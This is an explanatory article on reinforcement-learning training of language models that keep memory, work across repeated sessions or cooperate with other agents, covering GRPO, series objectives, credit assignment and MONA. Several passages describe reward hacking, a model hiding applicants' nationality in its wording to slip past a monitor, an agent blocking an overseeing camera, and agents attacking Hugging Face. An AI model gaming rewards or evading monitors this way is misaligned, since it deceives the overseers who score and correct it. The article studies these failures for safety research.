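# Training language models with memory, repeated sessions and other agents in reinforcement-learning environments

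## What reinforcement-learning environments contain and what deployment adds

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and changing the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it after first training the models to predict text. Usually, one model attempts one task, a program scores the attempt, and, before the next attempt, the developer's software erases whatever the model wrote or changed.

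Deployed models often work under conditions that ordinary training tasks lack. Some keep notes from one session to the next, some continue a task after its history has become too long to read at once, and some divide work among other models or negotiate with them. Researchers and AI companies have started to include these conditions in training. How much of the difference they have removed depends on what an ordinary training task contains and what deployment adds to it.

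### One coding task, from prompt to update

Suppose the task is to repair a program that miscalculates dates in leap years. The developer supplies a copy of the code from just before its human programmers fixed the fault, along with tests that the code fails. The model receives a prompt describing the problem. It writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a line of text in a set format that the software treats as a command, for instance to open a file. The software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next call. After perhaps thirty rounds, the model stops and a grader runs the tests. The score is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the result, not on the steps the model took.

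Barber and Denain use bug fixes of this kind as a stock example in their account of the industry, written for the research group Epoch AI and based on interviews with 18 people. They separate the environment (the actions open to the model and the surroundings that determine what those actions do) from the task (a prompt and a grader), though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. Many people in the industry use "environment" for the whole package of task, tools, simulated surroundings and scoring rule, and that wider sense is more convenient here.

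An episode is one run from a fresh start to a score, and a rollout is the full record of what the model did in it. When the episode ends, the software restores the original code so that the next attempt starts from the same place. The only lasting change is the one the training algorithm then makes to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the environment as a "partially observable Markov decision process". At step t, the environment is in a state s_t (the files and running programs), but the model sees only an observation o_t (the output of its last command). The model's action a_t is a piece of text. A transition function P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function scores what happened. The model is the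 policy π(a_t | h_t), which gives the probability of each action given the history h_t of all observations, actions and rewards so far. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. With an outcome reward, every reward before the last is zero.

A grader can only score what it checks, so models can converge on unintended solutions that still earn a high reward. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this problem "reward hacking". In the leap-year task, for example, if the copied repository still contains its later history, the model can look up the fix the human programmers made and paste it in. A researcher described this trick to Barber and Denain in an interview, and their interviewees consistently named robustness to such tricks as an environment's most important quality.

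### How GRPO turns scores into learning

The training algorithm needs a baseline to compare each score with, because a score of 1 may only mean that the task was easy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard method, trains a second network to estimate how well an unfinished attempt is likely to turn out. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute because it drops the second network. It instead runs the same prompt several times and compares the attempts with one another.

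Take four rollouts of the leap-year task, of which two pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean μ is 0.5 and their standard deviation σ is also 0.5. Each rollout's "advantage" is its distance from the mean in units of the standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

So the two successes get +1 and the two failures −1. Other results give other values:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
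|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A lone success gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure gets an equally large negative one. In the last row, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail contributes no learning signal, beyond a small term that keeps the model near its starting point. In its experiments, samples with nonzero advantages were accumulated until there were enough for a full update. The lack of signal from such groups also constrains people who build environments. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 tries.

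The update itself works on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. For each token in a rollout, the algorithm computes the ratio w between the probability that the changed model gives it and the probability that the old model gave it, and it raises the quantity

min( w·A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

If ε is 0.2, making a token from a successful rollout (A = +1) more probable improves the objective only until w reaches 1.2. For a token from a failed rollout (A = −1), making it less probable stops improving the objective once w falls to 0.8. This clipping keeps one lucky batch from moving the model too far, and a separate penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the overall effect as making the model "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others".

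Two details matter once memory and other agents enter. First, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a successful run wasted ten steps on the wrong file, those steps are reinforced too. Working out which decisions deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder when episodes are longer or involve more agents. Second, the update covers only what the model itself wrote. *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains models to use a search engine, masks out the text the search engine returns. A message from another agent, or an old note fetched from a store, would normally arrive the same way, as input. The model can learn to respond to it better, but the update does not train whoever wrote it.

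*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training the R1-Zero model on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Half of the reward scheme checked the answer against a known solution or a set of test cases, and the other half checked the format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model worked alone on each attempt, within a limit of 32,768 tokens that was later raised to 65,536. An attempt could affect later ones only through changes to the model's weights.

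### How people use models in late 2026

The largest published example of the other way of working is a mathematical one. In early September 2026 OpenAI set groups of agents (models that act through tools over many steps) to work on several famous open problems. One group of about 10,000, running at the same time and able to message one another, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the result came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work on that problem took 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion tokens of output. Spread evenly over 10,000 agents, that is some 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, or about 200 times the longest rollout in DeepSeek's training run. The real distribution was surely uneven, and training rollouts have very likely grown since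 early 2025. Still, an agent that writes 13 million tokens would fill even a context window of a million tokens many times over. (The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can attend to at once.)

Other features of that run differ just as much from the leap-year task. A group of nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, and OpenAI gave the result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to it, so the new version continued work that the earlier one had begun.

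This was an internal research effort with an unreleased model, and few customers run anything like it, so smaller teams may be the better guide to ordinary use. *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, an autumn 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 5.5. In those results, most of the benefit of adding agents came from going from one agent to ten, and larger teams mainly reached the same results sooner.

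Memory is a less obvious change. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists personalized chatbots, recommender systems and financial research among the applications that depend on storing and managing past information. In its scheme, a memory system forms candidate memories from what has just happened, merges them into the existing store (combining duplicates, settling conflicts and discarding what seems useless), and retrieves whatever is relevant to the current step. The paper also distinguishes memory that serves a single task from persistent memory, which lasts across tasks. A coding assistant's summary of its morning's work on the leap-year bug is single-task memory. If the assistant also records that this customer's tests take an hour and should run overnight, and reads that note next week while fixing something else, it is using persistent memory.

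### Five conditions

Five of the many differences between training and deployment concern memory, repeated use and the presence of other models. Each changes a specific part of the formal description.

| Condition | Example in deployment | What changes formally |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The harness replaces the context window during a task | A model spends two days rewriting a large program, and every few hours a summary takes the place of its working history | The policy acts on a summary instead of the full history h_t |
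| (b) Memory carries over between tasks | An assistant opens a new job by reading notes from last month's jobs for the same client | The policy also receives retrieved memory, and the store is not empty at the start |
| (c) What a model does in one episode affects later ones | A hurried fix on Monday leaves a fault that the model meets again on Thursday | The starting state s_0 depends on earlier actions |
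| (d) Other agents are present, including ones the model was not trained with | A purchasing agent bargains with a seller's agent from another company | The next state and the rewards depend on everyone's actions together |
| (e) The harness is the one used in deployment | The model trains inside the same coding product that customers run | The observations and available actions match those in use |

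The harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and any helper models. Condition (a) usually arises through compaction, in which the harness replaces a long working history with a summary so the model can continue the same task. Some developers now train compaction as a separate skill.

Conditions (b) and (c) are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A developer could create (b) without (c) by starting each training task with notes that another model wrote. The trained model would learn to read memory, but its own notes would be deleted at the end of the episode, so it would never be rewarded for writing good ones. The Monday-to-Thursday example can have (c) without (b), because the model may have no notes at all but has still changed the environment, and someone (perhaps the model itself) will have to deal with the changes. Having (c)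 in training means giving up the clean reset that makes the four rollouts in a GRPO group comparable. If they start from different codebases, a low score may reflect a worse starting codebase and not a bad decision.

Condition (d) can be met to different degrees. A model may train against copies of itself, with teammates that learn alongside it, or with a fixed cast of other models, and none of these is quite the same as meeting a stranger. Copies share habits, so a convention that works between them, such as an abbreviation or a way of taking turns, can fail with anyone else. Few public environments meet the condition in any form. Li and colleagues conclude that most existing frameworks handle only one agent. None of the more than forty environments they list for operating graphical interfaces and for web research has several agents, though plenty of game environments, such as Werewolf and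 Avalon, do. However, many of the environments they cover are benchmarks, and companies keep their own training environments private, so the survey is weak evidence of what the leading models have trained on. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews summarized by Understanding AI that the company now sometimes trains models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for messaging and encourages them to pursue goals together.

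As for (e), every environment has some harness, but harnesses vary in how closely they resemble the one used in deployment. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an investor's page about a podcast with the environment company Prime Intellect, lists the harness among an environment's basic parts, along with the task and the grading rubric. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving from bare repositories toward the tools programmers use, such as GitHub and issue trackers. A researcher at a laboratory considered many simulated websites buggy and useless. That complaint is about the simulated surroundings rather than the harness, but the concern is the same in both cases, that the model may be adapting to something no customer has.

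### What coverage does in an argument from training

A condition that occurs in deployment and is absent, or nearly so, from training is a coverage gap. Gaps matter for performance in the obvious way. They also matter for a common line of reasoning about safety, which goes roughly as follows:

1. In training, the model behaved well, and the scoring favoured good behaviour over bad.
2. Either deployment resembles training, or the dispositions that training produced also hold in new conditions.
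3. So the model will behave well in deployment.

Such reasoning may form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Without premise 2, the argument supports only a claim about the training environments. If a model behaves well in five million attempts at isolated problems, that is good evidence about how it will handle the next one, but much weaker evidence about what it will do with a year of its own notes or when another company's agent offers it a deal.

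No training set contains every situation, and a model that could handle only what it had already seen would be useless. Premise 2 therefore has two parts, resemblance and generalization, which need different evidence. To show resemblance, a developer can compare the training environments with records of real use, condition by condition. To show that dispositions generalize, the developer has to test the model in conditions it did not train on, and then argue that these represent the conditions nobody thought of. Generalization looks considerably harder to show for conduct than for skill, because the situations of most concern are rare and the model may be able to tell a test from real use. A gap between training and use can itself serve as a cue. If memory is always empty in training and never empty in use, a model could behave differently in the two settings just by responding to whether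 its memory is empty.

Closing a gap is also not enough on its own, because premise 1 has to hold in the new condition too. Suppose the leap-year environment now lets the model keep notes between tasks, but its grader still checks only the tests. A model that finds the human programmers' fix in the repository's history can write down where to look next time. Its scores go up, and training reinforces both copying the fix and recording where to find it. This environment covers condition (b) but weakens the safety argument.

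For this reason, a lack of skill in a new condition and bad conduct in it need separate treatment. Brown's account of OpenAI's early difficulties describes a lack of skill. The company had trained its previous reasoning models to think alone, and they performed worse when they received messages from peers. This was not misbehaviour, and the loss of performance gave the developer every reason to notice and fix it. The attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026 was bad conduct by agents that cooperated impressively. Hundreds of agents took part, and by Understanding AI's account they formed teams and divided up the work without being prompted.

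A model that is very bad at coordinating cannot collude effectively, so it may pass a test of its conduct among other agents only because it lacks the ability. If the developer then trains it to work in teams, the earlier result is very weak evidence of how the new model will behave, and the developer must rerun the test.

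## How rewards and credit change when episodes are joined and agents are added

To train a model under the conditions of real use, a developer has to change what training maximizes as well as what the environment contains. If the score covers only the current task, training does not reward a model for leaving good notes for the next one. If several models share one score, the score alone does not show which of them did the useful work.

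### From one episode to a series

For a single episode, training maximizes the expected value of R, the sum of the rewards:

J_one(π) = E[ r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T ] = E[ R ]

Now let the model go through N related episodes, and write R_0 for its total in the first, R_1 for the second, and so on. Training over the series looks for the policy with the highest value of

J_series(π) = E[ R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + … + γ^(N−1)·R_(N−1) ]

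The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward in the next episode counts during this one. This kind of training is called meta-reinforcement learning, because the model learns how to improve from one episode to the next. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective of this form for its method, LaMer. LaMer sets γ to 0.6 by default and has a second discount within each episode, which the formula above omits. The paper gives navigation as an example of what the objective can teach. In an unfamiliar building, the best plan for two episodes is often to find the target in the first and walk straight to it in the second.

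Suppose a model will work on an unfamiliar codebase for two episodes. It can spend the whole first episode exploring how the code fits together, which earns a reward of 0 in that episode and 0.8 in the second. Or it can make a safe, shallow fix in each episode and earn 0.3 both times.

| γ | Explore first: 0 + 0.8γ | Play safe twice: 0.3 + 0.3γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
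| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Exploring gives a higher return only if 0.8γ exceeds 0.3 + 0.3γ, which means γ must exceed 0.6. A longer series lowers this threshold because the model can use its knowledge more often. If the values 0.8 and 0.3 repeat in every later episode, the threshold is about 0.42 with three episodes and 0.375 if the series never ends.

One-episode training ignores rewards from later episodes. Suppose a GRPO group contains four first episodes, two in which the model explored and two in which it played safe. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, so exploring gets an advantage of −1 and playing safe gets +1. The 0.8 that exploring earns later is left out, whatever its size, so each update makes exploring rarer. Under the series objective with γ at 0.9, exploring returns 0.72 and playing safe returns 0.57, so the signs of the advantages reverse.

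One-episode training rewards exploration that helps before the reset, such as reading a file before editing it. A model may also explore when the benefit comes only after the reset, but this would be generalization, because the objective doesn't reward it.

### Memory as part of the state

For a second episode to benefit from the first, something has to survive the reset. It may be the text of the earlier attempt or a separate store of notes. Formally, the store M becomes part of the state. The policy becomes π(a_t | h_t, M), and each time the model writes, updates or deletes an entry, a fixed rule produces the next store:

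M_next = U(M, a_t)

*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) describes memory in nearly this way. The reset still restores the files and programs but leaves M unchanged, so the model now creates part of its own later input.

Writing a note uses tokens now and helps, if at all, only in a later episode. Under J_one the note earns no credit, and it slightly lowers the reward if the developer also penalizes long outputs. Under J_series it earns credit whenever later episodes go better because of it. Errors can also affect much later episodes. If the model fails in session 20, the cause could be what it did with its memory in that session, an entry that was already wrong in session 3, or a useful entry that it overwrote in session 12.

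Yan and colleagues conclude that memory makes the environment non-stationary, meaning that the same behaviour no longer leads to the same results as training goes on. That depends somewhat on whether the memory M counts as part of the state. If it does, the rules of the environment stay fixed, and training changes which memories the model tends to start from. A partner that learns is a harder case, because its learning changes the rules.

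### Partners that are also learning

The standard formal description of a cooperating team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, in which several agents share one situation and each sees only part of it. Each agent picks its action from what it sees, all the actions together determine what happens next, and the team gets a single reward. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different goals, so they do not fit this description and need a Markov game, in which every agent has its own reward. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, use a Markov game even for teams, so that they can reward a programmer and a tester differently.

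Both descriptions usually fix the number of agents in advance, which does not suit an orchestrator that launches subagents as it goes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) therefore lets the set of agents vary over time and treats launching or dismissing an agent as an action like any other.

Now look at the world from the position of agent 1. If both agents can see the state s, then the chance that agent 1's action a_1 leads to a next state s′ is

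P_1(s′ | s, a_1) = Σ π_2(a_2 | s) · P(s′ | s, a_1, a_2), summed over agent 2's possible actions a_2

The task's transition function, P, never changes. But the transition function that agent 1 faces, P_1, also depends on agent 2's policy, π_2. When training updates agent 2, P_1 changes, so agent 1 is now in a different environment.

Suppose a coder can attach an explanatory note to its code before a tester takes over. The pair succeeds 90 percent of the time if the tester reads the note, and 40 percent if the tester ignores it, because writing it used up time. Without a note, they succeed 50 percent of the time. Notes therefore improve the success rate only if the tester reads more than one in five of them. Early in training the tester reads one in ten, so the success rate with notes is 45 percent and the updates discourage the coder from writing them. If the tester read six in ten, the rate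 would be 70 percent. But once the coder stops writing notes, the tester has none to practise on and may never learn to read them that often. The pair can then get stuck at 50 percent even though each agent has adapted correctly to the other.

GRPO does not correct for this, because its ratio w accounts for how far the coder's own policy has moved since the rollout but not the tester's. Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025) warn in *MARFT* that naively applying single-agent methods to multi-agent settings often leads to unstable training, inactive agents and inefficient communication.

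Developers can train one agent while keeping its partners fixed. Zhang describes freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator as the cheapest arrangement and the most common in practice. The orchestrator then doesn't have to adapt to changing subagents, but it learns to manage one particular set, which may not be the set it works with later. Another approach, from older multi-agent research, is to train a critic, a network that predicts the team's return, and give it every agent's actions as input during training. Each agent still acts on its own observations once training is over.

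### One final score, many decisions

Even with well-behaved partners, a shared score at the end gives little information about any single decision. Zhang argues that the signal weakens as the record of a run gets longer, but doesn't give a rate because it depends on how noisy the task is. A toy model can illustrate the size of the effect. If a run consists of n independent decisions that each add or subtract one point, and the reward is their sum, the correlation between any one decision and the reward is 1/√n. This is 0.18 for 30 decisions and 0.026 for 1,500. The number of rollouts needed to detect the effect of one decision grows in proportion to n, so the longer run needs about fifty times as many.

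Real decisions depend on one another and differ in importance. In Zhang's example, a critic rescues a run of 1,500 steps with one message pointing out that a plan cannot work. Over a great many rollouts, such a message stands out because runs that contain it succeed more often, while the effects of routine remarks average out to zero. But in any single rollout, the update gives the message the same advantage as the routine remarks around it. With a shared reward, an idle agent on a winning team gets that advantage too, which is known as the free-rider or "lazy agent" problem.

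One remedy is to estimate what each agent added. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) converts the team's reward into a separate signal for each role, meant to reflect that role's marginal influence on the result. The simplest version is a difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score it would have had without a given agent. Difference rewards give too little credit when agents duplicate each other. If either of two agents could have fixed a bug alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. In the bug example, whichever agent arrives first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 0.5. An exact calculation needs the score of every possible subset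 of the team, or 1,024 subsets for ten agents, so in practice researchers sample some of them.

The decision to launch an agent is harder to credit. If an orchestrator launches a helper and the run succeeds, the record does not show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone. Comparing all runs that had a helper with all runs that did not would be misleading, since orchestrators presumably ask for help with harder problems. A developer needs to see the outcomes of both choices from the same point in the same run. A simulated environment can provide this if the software saves the state at that point and plays out each branch, but running the extra branches takes more compute.

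### When rollouts no longer share a prompt

Branching from a common point also matters for GRPO in general, because GRPO compares rollouts within a group, and the comparison is fair only if they all responded to the same prompt. This holds when one model answers one question, but with a team or a memory, the prompts start to differ almost immediately.

Zhao and colleagues show this with a coder and a tester who take turns. If the pair runs four times on one problem, the coder's first prompt is identical in all four runs, but its second contains the code and tests from the first turn, which differ between runs. From then on, each prompt has only one response in its group. The group's mean reward is that response's own reward, so its advantage is zero. Pooling responses to different prompts would make the group larger, but their rewards could not be compared fairly.

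One solution is to branch at every turn. The acting agent writes four candidate replies to the same prompt, a program scores each one, GRPO compares the four, and the run continues from the best. With two agents taking four turns each, this takes 32 replies, the same number as four complete runs. The main drawback is that every candidate needs an immediate score. This brings back the exploration problem at the level of turns, because the run follows the candidate with the best immediate score and drops moves that would earn nothing now but a lot later.

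Each role's score combines a team reward with a local reward. The coder's local reward is its program's pass rate. The tester's local reward is the share of its tests that a correct reference program passes, which the tester could raise by writing trivial tests. Only the team reward, which checks the coder's program against a trusted set of tests, discourages this.

Pooling rewards across roles can also produce misleading advantages. Suppose a planner's rewards on two tries are 0.9 and 0.7 and a checker's are 0.3 and 0.1. If the algorithm pools all four, the mean is 0.5, so the planner's worse attempt gets a positive advantage and the checker's better attempt gets a negative one. In an experiment in *Dr. MAS* (2026), using a single mean and standard deviation for all agents made training unstable and improvement slow. Using a separate mean and standard deviation for each agent gave the steadiest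 training and the best final performance.

*Compositional RL* (2026) groups outputs more loosely, pooling everything the trained model wrote in all the rollouts for one question, even though the prompts differed. It leaves out text by the model's collaborators. As a result, a question has more influence on the update when the team calls the trained model more often.

With memory, rollouts can enter the same session with different saved information, even when the roles and the questions stay the same. For example, one rollout might save a client's deadline in session 1 while another does not. When the client asks about the deadline in session 5, the first rollout scores 1 and the second scores 0, whatever else each did in that session. GRPO then reinforces everything the first rollout did in session 5 and discourages everything the second did. Yan and colleagues address this by replaying selected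 sessions several times from one saved memory, in addition to comparing full-length rollouts.

Small groups make all of this worse, because more of them end with identical scores and give no signal. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) had this problem with an all-or-nothing reward for exact answers and groups of four, the size that fitted on a single graphics processor. If a model succeeds 5 percent of the time, about 81 percent of groups of four contain no success, against 44 percent of groups of 16 and 4 percent of groups of 64. Large groups take the most compute when episodes are long and involve several agents.

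### Eight families of reward

If the final score is too weak a signal, a developer can add other signals. Zhang sorts the options into eight families and names the way a model is most likely to exploit each one.

| Family | What it scores | Typical exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome | The team's final result | Free-riding |
| Individual | Each agent's own result | Concentrating on subtasks that are easy to solve |
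| Role-specific | How well an agent fills its role | Standards for different roles that do not fit together |
| Process | Single steps or turns | Padding the work with extra steps |
| Tool use | The success of tool calls | Needless calls, or invented successes |
| Debate or verifier | Messages, as a judge rates them | Wordiness, or drifting into agreement with the judge |
| Orchestration | How the work was divided, such as the time saved | Launching agents that do nothing useful |
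| Hybrid | A weighted mix of the others | One term drowning out the rest |

The list is more useful for its terms than for its counts, because Zhang alone chose the 84 entries in the pool and labeled them by hand, and the pool includes benchmarks and older theory as well as training methods. Of the 51 entries with a reward label, 15 are hybrids and 10 use a shared outcome. Zhang calls hybrids the default in practice, but that seems to fit the larger systems better than the pool as a whole. One of these larger systems, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a hybrid reward with bonuses for parallel work that fade to zero during training.

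The table reflects a trade-off. The more often a reward arrives, the more easily the algorithm can find the decision responsible. But every extra reward is one more thing to exploit, and usually only the final outcome is firmly connected to what the developer wants. Zhang found no method in the pool that adjusts the weights of a hybrid automatically during training, so for now people set them by hand.

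All eight families, as Zhang defines them, score something that happens within one run. The series objective also scores what a run leaves behind for the next, and this is the part that worries some safety researchers.

### Learning to arrange one's own future

J_series rewards a model for any advantage it prepares for its later episodes, whether or not that advantage is knowledge. Suppose a coding assistant earns 1 point in each session in which it closes a fault report, and 0 if there is no report to close. If it repairs the cause of a fault on Monday, it earns 1 that day and 0 on Thursday, because the fault is gone. If it only patches the symptom, it earns 1 on Monday and another 1 on Thursday, when the fault returns. One-episode training gives both choices the same reward. Over the series, the repair is worth 1 and the patch is worth 1 + γ, so training favours the patch for any γ above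 zero. Formally, patching the symptom is the same kind of choice as exploring the codebase, because in both cases the model acts now to earn more in later episodes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this problem before language models were trained in these ways. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For instance, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its readers more predictable. It has an incentive to do the second if that would raise its score. The incentive is hidden if the learning algorithm behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the algorithm would learn to act on it.

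In one simple test, researchers had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point on the next step. The researchers set the learning algorithm to maximize only the present reward (a discount of zero), so the agent should always defect. It fails the test if it regularly cooperates, because that shows it is acting to increase its future reward. Plain learning algorithms nearly always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many agents then failed, although the reward and each learner's own objective had not changed. With a different outer loop, which maximized total reward over the last T steps, agents failed only when T was more than one. Q-learning, a standard method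 that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs with no outer loop, so a discount of zero does not guarantee that an agent will ignore future reward.

The outer loop in these tests unintentionally rewards long-term influence, which J_series is designed to reward. By the same reasoning, a developer who trains only on single episodes, but keeps whichever version of a model customers return to most, may also be rewarding long-term influence without intending to.

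Krueger and colleagues also tried a countermeasure, context swapping, which moves learners among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its earlier changes. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels, with a few exceptions of up to 20 percent. It did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and also shifted its readers' interests faster and further. These experiments in toy environments with tiny networks show that the choice of training procedure can produce such behaviour, but they provide little evidence about how readily a large language model would learn it.

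### Approval in place of later reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the foresight and dropping the later reward. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the reward expected afterwards. MONA maximizes only

r_MONA = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make that judgement without seeing what the action leads to. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an exploit needs at least two steps. The Google DeepMind group proves that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present ones. The present rewards include the overseer's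 approval, so a MONA agent still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good.

They compared the two methods in three environments.

- A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the environment scored on those same tests. The reward for the tests covered their correctness and ignored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training the model learned to write easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA the measured reward was lower and the code was better.
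- The same kind of model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the rewritten text alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for some applicants, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.
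- In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The safety benefit depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on results by having a frozen copy of the model finish the job and scoring the copy's decision. The hidden signal came back because the frozen copy also responded to the tone of the summaries.

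MONA also reduces performance, since almost by definition it collects less of the measured reward than ordinary training. The group's example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would be unlikely to have approved it in advance. A MONA agent does not learn plans that people cannot follow, whether harmful or brilliant. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised better monitoring instead. They add that MONA does not address single-step exploits, and that it removes an incentive to misbehave but does not guarantee good behaviour.

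*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests the grid world with a trained model as the overseer. In the original results, the agent blocked the camera 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training. MONA with a perfect overseer reduced this to zero and produced the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time. With Heath's best trained overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so much of the shortfall may be due to undertraining. Even so, the result falls far short of showing that an imperfect overseer can teach an agent to be useful.

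### The effects exist in deployment anyway

One reply to the objection is that a model will influence its own future conditions whether or not anyone trained it to. Once it has a memory and a codebase that nobody resets, it will have to work with its own earlier notes and hurried fixes. Krueger and colleagues make part of this argument themselves, noting that such influence is common in deployed systems and sometimes desirable. For example, a collision alarm makes collisions rarer and so falsifies its own predictions. They also think that relying on keeping the incentive hidden may be brittle, because a harmless-looking change to the training procedure can reveal it.

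They also note, in support of the reply, that having no incentive to change something is different from having an incentive to preserve it. One-episode training pushes the coding assistant toward neither the patch that will fail by Thursday nor the proper repair. Nobody has scored what the model leaves behind, so its behaviour there depends on how its training happens to generalize.

This is a good argument for putting lasting effects into training environments, but a weaker one for rewarding them through later scores, because a developer can do the first without the second. Episodes can share a memory and a codebase while each is scored on its own result plus an overseer's opinion of the state the model left them in. In the unfamiliar codebase example, if the overseer judged the knowledge worth 0.5, the gap between 0.8 and 0.3, exploring would score 0.5 in total and the safe fix 0.3. The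 overseer could also mark down a patch that hides a fault. But if the overseer judged the knowledge worth less than 0.3, exploring would score lower than the safe fix, and the model would never learn to explore.

Nobody has shown that this works over many sessions. The MONA experiments stayed within single episodes, and those with language models had only two steps. Until someone does, the choice probably depends on how easily a model can influence the later score. The series objective looks fairly safe when that score comes from thorough tests that the model cannot alter. It looks riskier when the score is a customer's satisfaction, because the model can use every earlier session to influence the customer.

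## What developers report about training their production models

Several companies have described how they trained models they later sold. They write most about work that outlasts the context window and work divided among agents. Their accounts have the advantage of covering training at a scale few universities could match. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters (weights), and the training of its successor, K3, used 51 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines), according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

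However, developers choose which results to publish, often from tests they wrote themselves. They also rarely repeat a large training run with one component removed to measure its contribution. Most of the claims below lack such a comparison, called an ablation.

### An orchestrator that learns to delegate

Moonshot released K2.5 in late January 2026 and published a technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), in early February. Part of the report is about speed. An agent that makes its tool calls one after another needs time in proportion to the number of calls, and on a large enough task it runs out of permitted steps or of context. In Moonshot's alternative, Agent Swarm, an orchestrator creates subagents, hands each one a subtask and lets them work at the same time. The company trains the orchestrator by parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). One episode goes roughly as follows:

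1. The orchestrator receives a task, along with tools for creating subagents and assigning them work.
2. At each stage, it either calls an ordinary tool itself or launches a group of subagents.
3. Each subagent works in a context of its own and returns only its result. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from earlier in training.
4. The orchestrator reads these results as it would read the output of a search, and carries on until it has an answer.
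5. A grader scores the run, and the update changes only the orchestrator.

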